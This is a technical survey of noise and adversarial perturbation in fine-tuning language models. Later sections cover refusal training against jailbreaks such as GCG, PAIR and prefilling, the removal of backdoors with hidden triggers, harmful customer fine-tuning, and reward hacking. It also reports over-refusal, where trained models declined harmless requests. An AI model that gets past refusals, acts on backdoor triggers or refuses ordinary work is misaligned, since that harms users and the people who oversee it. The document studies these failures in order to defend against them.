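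The table compares median scores for RoBERTa-large. The FreeLB scores come from five runs by Zhu and colleagues, and the others come from ten runs each. Ordinary training here includes a longer training period and a correction to the optimiser. QQP is a paraphrase task, and SST-2 is the task of judging whether a passage from a film review is positive.

| Task | Ordinary | R3F | SMART | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
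| MNLI | 90.8 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| QQP | 92.1 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| RTE | 87.4 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 91.2 | 83.9 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 68.4 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 96.8 |

R3F beats SMART on five of the seven tasks. Its largest lead is on MRPC, where SMART's median is below that of ordinary training, which suggests that many of the SMART runs went wrong. R3F is ahead of FreeLB on three tasks and behind on four, and the gap is never more than 0.6 points. Aghajanyan and colleagues' main comparison favoured R3F more because it compared R3F's best run out of ten with FreeLB's medians. In their comparison of best runs, SMART led R3F on RTE by 92.0 to 88.5, but that test has only 277 examples, so the gap is about ten answers.

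These results support the claim that random noise can do about as well as an adversary on ordinary accuracy, with two thirds of the compute or less. But they don't isolate the adversary's effect, because SMART also has a proximal term that R3F lacks, and FreeLB lacks R3F's consistency term. A better control would run SMART with and without the adversarial search, leaving its consistency term and everything else unchanged.

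R3F also needed little enough compute to use on larger tasks. On Reddit TIFU, a summarisation task, it raised a standard measure of overlap with human summaries from 24.2 to 30.3. On XNLI, which tests a model in 15 languages after fine-tuning, it raised average accuracy from 80.9% to 81.2%. Neither experiment included an adversarial method for comparison.

### Noise or dropout

Aghajanyan and colleagues set σ to 0.00001, the same size as SMART's budget. For a smooth model, the consistency term shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so noise this small should add very little to it. But they also used dropout of 0.1, which normally disables a new random set of units in each forward pass during training. If R3F's two passes differed in this way, most of the difference between p and q probably came from dropout, not the noise.

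*R-Drop* (2021) deliberately uses dropout for this purpose. It penalises the divergence between the outputs of two passes with different dropout masks, and has no adversary. If R3F and SMART worked mainly by penalising this same divergence, that would explain why random and adversarial perturbations gave such similar results. Running R3F with dropout on and σ set to zero would test this.

A later comparison, *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues, 2022), found much smaller benefits from R3F on 13 tasks with BERT-large. R3F beat ordinary fine-tuning on six tasks, did worse on five and tied on two. Only three gains exceeded one point. The largest, 14.9 points on the science task SciTail, was mostly due to ordinary fine-tuning scoring only 71.6, while most other methods scored about 94. Adding Gaussian noise to embeddings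 during training, without a consistency term, matched or beat R3F on 12 of the 13 tasks.

Some features of this comparison may work against R3F. Razdaibiedina and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method and limited seven of the data sets to 10,000 training examples. They also discarded failed runs, which hides any benefit from preventing failures. They left out FreeLB and SMART because R3F had reportedly outperformed both, so their results don't show whether an adversary would have done better than noise.

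### Representational collapse

Aghajanyan and colleagues argue that R3F helps because it reduces what they call representational collapse. A pre-trained model's representations contain information useful for many tasks, and fine-tuning on one task may destroy the information that task doesn't need. To measure this effect, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained only a new linear layer on its outputs for each of six other tasks. R3F or R4F did best on every task and ordinary fine-tuning did worst, with SMART in between.

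In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on SST-2 and then on QNLI, QQP and RTE in turn, testing after each stage how well a linear layer could solve SST-2. Performance fell with ordinary fine-tuning but changed much less with their method. When they repeated a similar sequence of tasks three times, R4F again preserved the representations better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The experiments are good evidence that noise can preserve general information at least as well as SMART's adversary, but weaker evidence that preserving it causes the higher scores, because a method could improve both independently. R3F also matches the theory behind it only loosely. The theory limits how far each update may move the representations, but R3F's penalty compares predictions for two nearby inputs under the same weights. SMART's proximal term is closer to the theory because it compares current weights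 with earlier ones.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. Their method penalises the model when its pre-trained representations can no longer be recovered from its fine-tuned ones, either directly or through a small network. One of its two versions had the best score on 10 of the 13 tasks. Preventing collapse therefore seems to help, and it does not require an adversary or noise.

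### An adversary that only chooses what to prune

The evidence is different when the outcome is accuracy under attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses an adversary only at the start of training, to decide which parts of BERT-base to keep. The method gives an importance coefficient to every attention head (a unit that combines information from different tokens) and every neuron in certain layers. It trains these coefficients and the weights together against a FreeLB adversary, with a sparsity penalty that pushes the coefficients towards zero. The set of important parts usually settles within 0.15 to 0.3 passes through the data. The method then deletes the least important parts, resets the remaining weights to their pre-trained values, and fine-tunes them without an adversary.

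The final weights therefore never train on an adversarial example, so any benefit must come from the choice of parts. Xi and colleagues removed the adversarial loss from the selection stage in one test and the sparsity penalty in another. Accuracy under attack means accuracy against TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. IMDB contains film reviews, and AG News contains news articles sorted by topic.

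| Selection of parts | IMDB, clean / attacked | SST-2, clean / attacked | AG News, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.8% / 63.8% | 92.8% / 28.8% | 94.4% / 41.0% |
| No adversarial loss | 92.0% / 6.4% | 92.2% / 13.9% | 94.6% / 31.0% |
| No sparsity penalty | 87.5% / 31.2% | 91.3% / 8.5% | 92.5% / 31.2% |
| Random choice | 91.1% / 6.2% | 90.9% / 9.1% | 94.0% / 19.4% |

Removing the adversary changed clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 57.4 points on IMDB, 14.9 on SST-2 and 10.0 on AG News. The adversary was not sufficient by itself, since removing the sparsity penalty lowered accuracy under attack even more on SST-2 and by almost as much on AG News. No run used random noise in the selection stage, so some of the adversary's contribution might have come from noise.

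Text length probably explains part of the difference between the data sets. TextFooler queried an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT an average of 922 times per IMDB review, 383 times per AG News article and 123 times per SST-2 sentence. A long review gives the attacker many words to replace, and the ordinary model kept only 11.8% accuracy on IMDB. But a long review also tends to contain several statements of opinion, so a model that uses all of them can become much more robust. An SST-2 sentence may have only one word that conveys an opinion, and the best of the seven methods that Xi and colleagues compared reached 29.4%. On AG News, the ordinary model already kept 28.6%, perhaps because many names and technical terms often make an article's topic clear, and this left less room for the adversary to improve accuracy.

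Xi and colleagues also pruned different amounts, deleting 40% of the neurons for IMDB, 30% for SST-2 and 20% for AG News. The falls in accuracy ranked in the same order, and the choice of neurons matters more when more are deleted.

The IMDB result also depended on how the network was pruned. The full method ranks neurons across the whole network, and heads in nearly the same way. When Xi and colleagues instead deleted the same share from every layer, accuracy under attack fell from 63.8% to 1.2%, although the adversary was still present and clean accuracy stayed above 91%. The 57-point fall may therefore reflect how much robustness on IMDB depends on which neurons and heads are kept, as well as the adversary's strength. Three data sets are too few to separate the effects of text length, topic and pruning.

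### NEFTune and longer answers

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, applied random noise to instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to answer requests by training it on example answers. NEFTune has no consistency term and simply trains the model on noisy embeddings. For a text of L tokens with d numbers per embedding, it draws Ld random numbers between −1 and 1 and multiplies each by

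α/√(Ld)

where α sets the strength. The square of such a random number averages 1/3, so the squared length of the whole noise vector averages Ld × 1/3 × α²/(Ld) = α²/3. Its length is therefore about α/√3, however long the text is. With α = 5 and d = 4,096, no number changes by more than 0.0035 in a text of 512 tokens, or 0.0069 in one of 128 tokens, but the total length is about 2.9 in both cases.

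Jain and colleagues took NEFTune's noise scaling from adversarial training. FreeLB uses the same rule for its random starting point, and with K = 1 it would train only on that point, as NEFTune does. Comparing NEFTune with FreeLB therefore comes close to a random-perturbation control.

The comparison used LLaMA-1-7B, an early open model from Meta, and AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is how often it picks the new answer. The win rate was 62.3% without noise, 63.5% with tuned FreeLB, and 67.5% with NEFTune. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so FreeLB's gain could be chance, and NEFTune's four-point lead over FreeLB is only suggestive. The adversary's extra steps brought no visible advantage, but the comparison covers only one model and one data set.

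The main results are for LLaMA-2-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Length is the average number of characters per answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, NEFTune | Length, ordinary | Length, NEFTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

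Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so the noise seems to have changed the way the models answered more than their knowledge or reasoning ability. People and judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, so length may explain part of the gain.

Jain and colleagues tried to separate the effect of noise from that of longer answers, using models fine-tuned on Alpaca. Asking the model trained without noise for a "long and comprehensive" response raised its average answer from 375 to 621 characters and its win rate from 32.4% to 48.0%, just over half of the gain from noise. Preventing it from stopping before 250 tokens produced answers of 1,111 characters, slightly longer than NEFTune's 1,058, but a win rate of only 38.6%. Length alone is therefore not enough to match NEFTune. But a model that can't stop may just pad its answers, so this control doesn't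 show how well a model that had learned to write good long answers would do. Fine-tuning without noise on longer answers to the same instructions would be a fairer test.

Results for different types and strengths of noise are further evidence that longer answers do not simply win more often. With ChatGPT as the judge, Gaussian noise produced longer answers than uniform noise (1,371 characters versus 1,062) but a slightly lower win rate (60.9% versus 62.6%). Stronger uniform noise shortened answers to 820 characters, with a win rate of 61.9%.

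Jain and colleagues also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves, in random order. They preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 cases and the ordinary model's in 30, with 22 ties, so NEFTune won 74.6% of the decided cases. GPT-4 gave NEFTune a score of 92.8% against the same model, exaggerating NEFTune's advantage.

Jain and colleagues suggest that noise reduces overfitting to the example answers. The NEFTune model fitted the Alpaca data less closely but had a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, and it repeated less of the exact wording of its training answers. Less overfitting could explain why noise led to longer answers after training on Alpaca, whose own answers average only 270 characters. It explains the Evol-Instruct result less well, because there noise raised the average answer length from 864 to 1,404 characters, closer to the training average of 1,356. Jain and colleagues acknowledge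 that they don't conclusively understand why the method works.

### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

More recent work has returned to adversaries for models that score text. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied three kinds of these models. A retriever finds passages that may answer a query, a reranker puts them in order, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers, often to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. For all three, failure is easy to define as giving an irrelevant or worse text the higher score.

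Tamber and colleagues compared five kinds of training, and a combination of all except paraphrasing. PGD takes one gradient step on the embeddings from a random start. HotFlip uses gradients to choose tokens to swap. The other three use, respectively, simple edits such as misspellings and deleted words, insertions of unrelated text or of the query, and paraphrases. The table gives the loss on unattacked development data (lower is better), followed by effectiveness (higher is better). Effectiveness means the quality of the top ten results for search models and agreement with known preferences for reward models.

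| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.879 / 57.0 | 0.660 / 61.5 | 0.184 / 63.3 |
| Simple edits | 0.875 / 57.4 | 0.653 / 62.1 | 0.174 / 63.0 |
| HotFlip | 0.877 / 56.8 | 0.658 / 61.5 | 0.176 / 63.2 |
| PGD | 0.860 / 58.1 | 0.630 / 62.2 | 0.174 / 63.3 |
| Insertions | 0.879 / 57.0 | 0.657 / 61.9 | 0.173 / 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 0.877 / 57.3 | 0.652 / 62.3 | 0.171 / 62.7 |
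| Combination | 0.866 / 57.7 | 0.640 / 62.4 | 0.177 / 62.9 |

The loss fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, partly because Tamber and colleagues chose the strength of each individual method that gave the lowest loss on the same development data. Effectiveness, a more independent test, rose for most of the search models, by up to 1.1 points. Among the reward models, it rose only with insertions, by 0.1 points, and paraphrasing gave both the lowest loss and the lowest effectiveness. A lower loss on clean data therefore does not reliably indicate a better reward model, although Tamber and colleagues caution that the benchmarks for such models have known problems.

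PGD gave the largest fall in loss for both search models. The comparison didn't include random embedding noise, so the gradient step may not be the cause. Training on simple edits doesn't use gradients, so it allows a rough comparison with HotFlip. The next table shows the average number of token swaps a HotFlip attack needed, counting failed attacks as 512.

| Training | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
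|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 62 | 94 |
| Simple edits | 20 | 106 | 176 |
| HotFlip | 18 | 178 | 258 |

For rerankers and reward models, training on simple edits gave about half the protection of HotFlip training, or less. For retrievers, it did slightly better than HotFlip training, but neither helped much. Protection also depended on the kind of attack. Inserting unrelated sentences into the better answer raised its score in 2.3% of trials with the ordinary reward model, 2.0% after PGD training, and 0.03% after training on insertions.

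Robust reward models proved useful even when their clean performance was no better. Tamber and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, using reward models that had received the combined training. A judge model preferred the resulting chatbot's answers to those of a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model, by 46.3% to 42.6% in one setting and 46.1% to 39.9% in another. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also stayed closer to the original model, which is consistent with less reward hacking. A stronger version of the combined training gave similar results, even though the reward model it produced had a higher loss on clean data than the ordinary one.

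## Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and activations

FreeLB and SMART perturb embeddings mainly to make models more accurate on ordinary text. In 2024, researchers adapted the idea to chat models, hoping to make them refuse harmful requests more reliably. Developers already train these models to refuse, but a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around that training) can still get a harmful answer. Training on text jailbreaks takes a lot of compute because finding each one requires a long search. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, an earlier method that searches over text, needed 2,570 forward and backward passes per adversarial example, while the paper's own search over embeddings needed 20.

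The saving is useful only if robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under text attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, but their tests with text jailbreaks also support the conclusion that robustness carries over.

### The parts of the loss

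Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses two sets of data. One contains harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer h and a refusal s, which is always the same short apology. The other contains ordinary prompts u with good answers a. Averaged over the data, the loss is

L(θ) = −½ log p(s | x + δ) + ½ log p(h | x + δ) − log p(a | u)

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The third preserves ordinary usefulness. Without it, a model could do well by refusing everything.

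The only adversarial part of the formula is δ, which is added to the embeddings of the harmful request. Gradient ascent searches for the δ that makes h most likely in ten steps, and ε limits the Euclidean length of the change to each token's embedding. If δ = 0, the formula describes ordinary refusal training.

A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary prompts. It compares the trained model with the original one, whose probabilities are p₀, and minimises

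(m − 1/(2β))², where m = log[ p(s | x + δ) / p(h | x + δ) ] − log[ p₀(s | x) / p₀(h | x) ]

With β = 0.25, the target for m is 2. Training therefore aims to make the odds of a refusal against the harmful answer under attack e², or about 7.4, times the original model's odds without an attack. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, which helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

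Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, instead of embeddings. In the version of Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the adversary perturbs four layers, at the positions of the prompt only. The loss on harmful requests is

−log p(s | x, δ) − log(1 − p(h | x, δ))

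Another term keeps the model useful, either by training it on good answers to ordinary prompts or by penalising any change in its predictions on them.

To make the harmful answer less likely, CAT minimizes log p(h), while Sheshadri and colleagues minimize −log(1 − p(h)). When p(h) falls from 1% to 0.1%, the first term falls by 2.3 and the second by only 0.009. CAT therefore keeps lowering p(h) long after the harmful answer has become unlikely, and needs a cut-off to stop it. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried −log(1 − p(h)) but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used it successfully, so a finding about one part of the loss may not hold in a different training setup.

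### Why the untouched model is a poor baseline

CAT lowered the success rate of GCG, a standard automated jailbreak method, from 70% to 5% on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Compared with the untouched model, the CAT model was trained with the perturbation, but also with more refusal examples, a penalty on harmful answers, ordinary prompts and several hundred more updates. Any of these additions could account for part of the 65-point drop. Damage to the model could also contribute, since a model that writes worse answers is also less useful for harmful requests.

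Excessive refusal may also explain some of the measured robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same imperative style as the harmful training requests. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered 97.5% of them before CAT and 65% after. The model trained with R2D2 answered 42.5%, and refused even to tell a story. Such a model has partly learned to refuse a style of sentence, and its refusals will count as robustness in a jailbreak test that uses the same style.

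### Removing the perturbation

Xhonneux and colleagues ran a no-adversary control for CAPO. The table shows GCG's success rate.

| Training | Gemma 2B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 70% | 25% |
| CAPO's loss without a perturbation | 67.5% | 27.5% |
| CAPO, ten-step adversary | 17.5% | 0% |
| CAPO, one-step adversary | 7.5% | |

The test has 40 requests, so each request is 2.5 percentage points. Without the perturbation, the loss led GCG to succeed on one more request in one model and one fewer in the other. With the perturbation, GCG succeeded on 20 fewer requests on Gemma and 11 fewer on Phi-3-mini than in the control. A single gradient step was enough on Gemma, much as one step of power iteration was enough for virtual adversarial training.

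The control also changes the estimate of how much the adversary lowers test scores. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, the original Gemma model scored 71.4%, compared with 80.8% in the control and 68.8% with the adversary. The adversary appears to lower the score by 2.6 points relative to the original model, but by 12 points relative to the control. By contrast, Phi-3-mini's adversarial run scored 2.6 points above its control.

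CAPO's adversarial run may have an advantage over the control because it trains refusals harder. Without a perturbation, training stops raising the odds of refusal once they have risen 7.4-fold on the plain request. With a perturbation, the odds must reach that target under attack, so they probably rise further on the plain request. A control with a smaller β, and hence a higher target, would test this. Xhonneux and colleagues report no such control for CAT, whose loss has no comparable target.

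Sheshadri and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. One was untouched, one received refusal training alone, and one received refusal training with perturbations of both embeddings and activations. The table gives success rates for six tests. In the prefilling test, the model has to continue an answer that already has a compliant opening.

| Test | Untouched | Refusal training | With the adversary |
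|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Average | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |

Here refusal training alone accounts for 13.6 points of the 17.8-point drop in the average. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore overstate the adversary's contribution about fourfold. But the adversary removes about 70% of the successes that remain after refusal training, and on PAIR refusal training alone made the model worse. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly from 63.9% to 61.3%, and training took nine times as many passes through the model.

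The two controls gave different results for refusal training alone, possibly because the recipes differ so much. Sheshadri and colleagues used varied refusals written by another model, while Xhonneux and colleagues used one fixed sentence. The starting models and the losses also differed.

The adversary contributed more when the training data didn't contain the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on harmful behaviour, and tried to remove the backdoors without knowing the triggers. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. In one model, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and +2.7 after the same training with a latent adversary, which perturbs the model's activations. Preference training alone left the score negative in all five models. A latent adversary can produce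 the harmful behaviour without finding its trigger, so the model can learn to suppress that behaviour.

The adversary's goal mattered too. In another run on Llama-3, the adversary tried only to prevent the refusal, not to steer the model towards the harmful answer. The resulting model was as robust or slightly less robust in most tests, but much less robust to prefilling and GCG. This run also searched for a damaging perturbation, so the result is evidence that the perturbation's direction matters, not just its presence.

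Neither group compared its adversary with random noise. Their results therefore don't show how much robustness a model would gain from being trained to refuse under random perturbations of its embeddings or activations, which would need no search.

### Random perturbations of activations

In an earlier paper, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) did include random noise. They implanted backdoors in several models and then fine-tuned them on clean data. They compared a latent adversary, an adversary on the pixels or embeddings, and random perturbations of the activations with the same norm as the latent adversary's. They ran each method at several budgets, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single noise strength.

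With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the latent adversary gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness throughout, for both backdoors and 18 kinds of attack absent from training. The results for text were less clear. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the latent adversary beat random noise only in the runs that balanced clean and robust performance most evenly. In Llama-2-7B-chat, which of the two adversaries removed backdoors better depended on the fine-tuning data. In some runs, fine-tuning on clean data with any of the three kinds of perturbation made a backdoor stronger.

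The comparison suggests that the large advantage of adversarial over random perturbations in images may not carry over to language models. These experiments do not establish whether that is true for refusal training, because Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and their adversary raised the loss on good text instead of steering the model towards a harmful answer.

### Vaccine and later fine-tuning

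Companies that let customers fine-tune their models face another risk. A small share of harmful examples in a customer's data can undo the model's refusal training. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, try to prevent this by changing only the company's own safety training, before any customer data arrives. They observed that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's hidden embeddings, the outputs of its layers, and therefore train the model to give safe answers while an adversary shifts them:

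min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of the average loss on safe answers, with δ_l added to the output of layer l ]

One gradient step approximates the inner maximum. If g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l, and g is all these gradients concatenated, then the perturbation to layer l is δ_l = ρ · g_l/‖g‖. A second pass computes the update to the weights, so training takes about twice as long.

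The loss has no separate terms for harmful answers or ordinary usefulness. Setting ρ to zero gives ordinary supervised training on safe answers, so the main baseline is a control without an adversary. In one experiment, after safety training, Llama-2-7B learned to classify film reviews from 1,000 customer examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score, the share of unsafe answers to 500 harmful prompts, was 55.2% with ordinary safety training and 48.2% with Vaccine. Accuracy on the customer's task was 94.4% and 93.8%, respectively. With 20% harmful examples, Vaccine's advantage in harmful score shrank from 7 points to 3.4.

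Huang and colleagues also replaced the gradient-based perturbation with Gaussian noise. The table omits their weakest noise setting, a variance of 0.0001.

| Perturbation | Harmful score | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Random, variance 0.001 | 56.4% | 93.8% |
| Random, variance 0.005 | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| Random, variance 0.01 | 53.6% | 69.6% |
| Random, variance 0.1 | 37.2% | 56.4% |
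| Random, variance 1 | 16.6% | 46.6% |
| Gradient, ρ = 0.01 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| Gradient, ρ = 0.1 | 56.8% | 95.0% |
| Gradient, ρ = 1 | 54.4% | 94.4% |
| Gradient, ρ = 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% |
| Gradient, ρ = 5 | 46.2% | 92.8% |
| Gradient, ρ = 10 | 44.2% | 89.0% |

Their text highlights a gradient setting with a harmful score 7 points lower and accuracy 19.8 points higher than random noise with a variance of 0.005. It lists the gradient setting as ρ = 0.2, but the figures are those for ρ = 2. The 19.8-point gap depends on choosing a noise level that already damages the model. Compared with the mildest noise in the table, ρ = 2 has almost the same accuracy and a harmful score 7.4 points lower. This comparison gives a better estimate of the gradient's contribution, though each harmful score has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

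Strong noise lowers the harmful score much further, but only by ruining the model. The model with a harmful score of 16.6% classifies film reviews as positive or negative no more accurately than guessing, which gets about 50% right. It may give few harmful answers because it rarely answers coherently.

The two scales also measure different things, since ρ limits the length of the whole perturbation and the variance applies to each number separately. Huang and colleagues say only that they add the noise "to the model". If they add it to the same hidden embeddings, a variance of 0.001 gives a standard deviation of 0.032. Each token has 4,096 numbers per layer, so the noise on one token in one layer has a length of about 0.032 × √4,096, or 2. That equals the maximum length the gradient method allows at ρ = 2 for all tokens and layers together. The random perturbation would then be many times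 longer in total but still less useful, which is good evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters.

### Singular values of the embedding matrix

Why should perturbing embeddings protect against text at all? Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analyse a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer that reads N worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An embedding matrix W first transforms each example. In training, an adversary may change each embedded example by at most ε. In testing, it changes M of the original examples by at most r each. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's expected error under attack is at most

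O( (1 + Mr²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

The training budget ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger budget lowers the bound, even though the test perturbs inputs rather than embeddings. Suppose W has singular values of 2 and 1. With ε = 1, the fraction Σσᵢ⁴/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) is 17/2, or 8.5. With ε = 2, it is 17/17, or 1. If ε stays at 1 and both singular values are 1, it is 2/2, which is also 1. The bound is therefore lower for embedding matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small.

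A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, because the actual error may be far below the bound. The bound also has a constant term that doesn't shrink as ε grows, and W is learned in training, so its singular values may change when ε does. The model in the theorem performs regression and does not involve refusal, so the theorem concerns only the perturbation, not the other parts of CAT's loss.

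Fu and Wang tested the idea on chat models by adding a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. They call the result ER-CAT. The table shows success rates averaged over their six jailbreak methods, and the win rate measures usefulness compared with an older OpenAI model.

| Model | CAT: jailbreak success / win rate | ER-CAT: jailbreak success / win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% / 36.7% | 10.9% / 65.1% |
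| Mistral-7B | 4.9% / 15.8% | 5.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 12.4% / 67.5% | 5.7% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% / 45.7% | 2.5% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% / 77.1% | 9.0% / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 6.1% / 41.8% | 6.3% / 40.4% |

ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful and slightly less robust. It made Llama-2 and Qwen more robust and slightly less useful. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma, it did worse on both average usefulness and average robustness.

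The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight on the refusal terms from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. That change alone could make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened to Vicuna and Mistral under ER-CAT. Varying the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect on robustness or usefulness. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser cancels much of the change in the penalty's weight by rescaling gradients. Running CAT with a refusal weight of 0.1 and no penalty would show whether the singular values matter in practice.

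### Coverage of the prompt distribution

A thorough search around each training prompt can't help with prompts far from all of them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this explains why adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings of requests they otherwise refuse. They distinguish the error that arises when a small data set represents the full range of harmful requests poorly from the error due to an imperfect search for δ, which is the only one of the two that CAT reduces.

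Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), therefore widens the data. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, not just continue it, to generate varied requests that fit a known harmful answer. For each type of harmful behaviour, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 requests and kept the 16 that were most effective at getting harmful answers from the model they were about to train. They then ran CAT on the resulting 1,600 requests, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary prompts.

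Their theoretical argument bounds the gap between the average worst-case losses on real and generated requests. If the loss is at most B in absolute value, and the average total variation distance between the two distributions is at most τ, the gap is at most 2Bτ. For example, with B = 5 and τ = 0.1, the two average losses differ by at most 1.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. CAT's loss contains logarithms of probabilities, which can become very large in magnitude, and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that limited them. Keeping only the most effective 1.6% of the generated requests changes their distribution and may move it away from that of real requests. The bound also ignores the fact that the 1,600 requests are a finite sample.

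The experimental comparison is better controlled. Hu and colleagues trained the CAT baseline with the same modified loss, optimiser settings and number of updates as DAT. They tuned the shared settings on CAT, which if anything favours the baseline, and report substantially higher robustness with DAT. The generated requests were more varied than those from two standard attacks, with an average similarity of 0.178, where 1 means identical.

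Both arms perturb the embeddings, so the gain in this comparison can be attributed to the prompts, not to the embedding adversary. But selecting the prompts that work best against the model makes the data harder as well as broader, and is itself a form of adversarial pressure. Training on 16 randomly chosen generated requests per behaviour would separate the effect of variety from that of difficulty.

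### Recovery after a compliant opening

Broader data still doesn't determine what a model does after it starts a harmful answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) distinguishes safe entry, or starting with a refusal, from recovery, or turning back after a compliant opening. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. Training on a fixed refusal teaches the model what to write after "Sorry", but doesn't directly teach it what to write after the first words of a harmful answer.

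Let r(w) be the probability that the model eventually refuses when its answer begins with w. It is an average over the possible next tokens v:

r(w) = Σ p(v | w) · r(w followed by v)

Only the model's choices at w and afterwards affect r(w). Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that if training never reaches w or its continuations, two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from w and the other never does. If both models reach w in one answer out of 1,000, their refusal rates measured from the start of the answer differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary jailbreak test would barely show the difference.

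Penalising a known harmful answer, as CAT and DAT do, doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose that after a compliant opening, the model has a 60% chance of writing the next token of the known answer, a 30% chance of continuing to comply with different wording, and a 10% chance of starting to refuse. The penalty lowers the 60%, but the freed probability can go to the other compliant wording as easily as to the refusal.

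The proofs assume that a model can set its probabilities at each point independently. Real networks share weights between all points, so training at one affects the others. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, refusal training alone cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 13.5%, although it included no examples of recovery. Training on fixed refusals can therefore improve recovery, though it doesn't guarantee it.

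Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) trains recovery directly. The model answers an attacked prompt, and a frozen copy of it reads the original request, sometimes with an added instruction to refuse. At every token of the model's own answer, ASD compares the probabilities that the two give to the next token, and moves the model towards the frozen copy. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of continuing to comply and a 10% chance of turning back, while the copy has 20% and 80%. The loss at that token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

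0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

and it reaches zero when the model's probabilities match the copy's. The method applies this loss only to answers that a judge considers harmful. A similar loss on ordinary prompts limits other changes.

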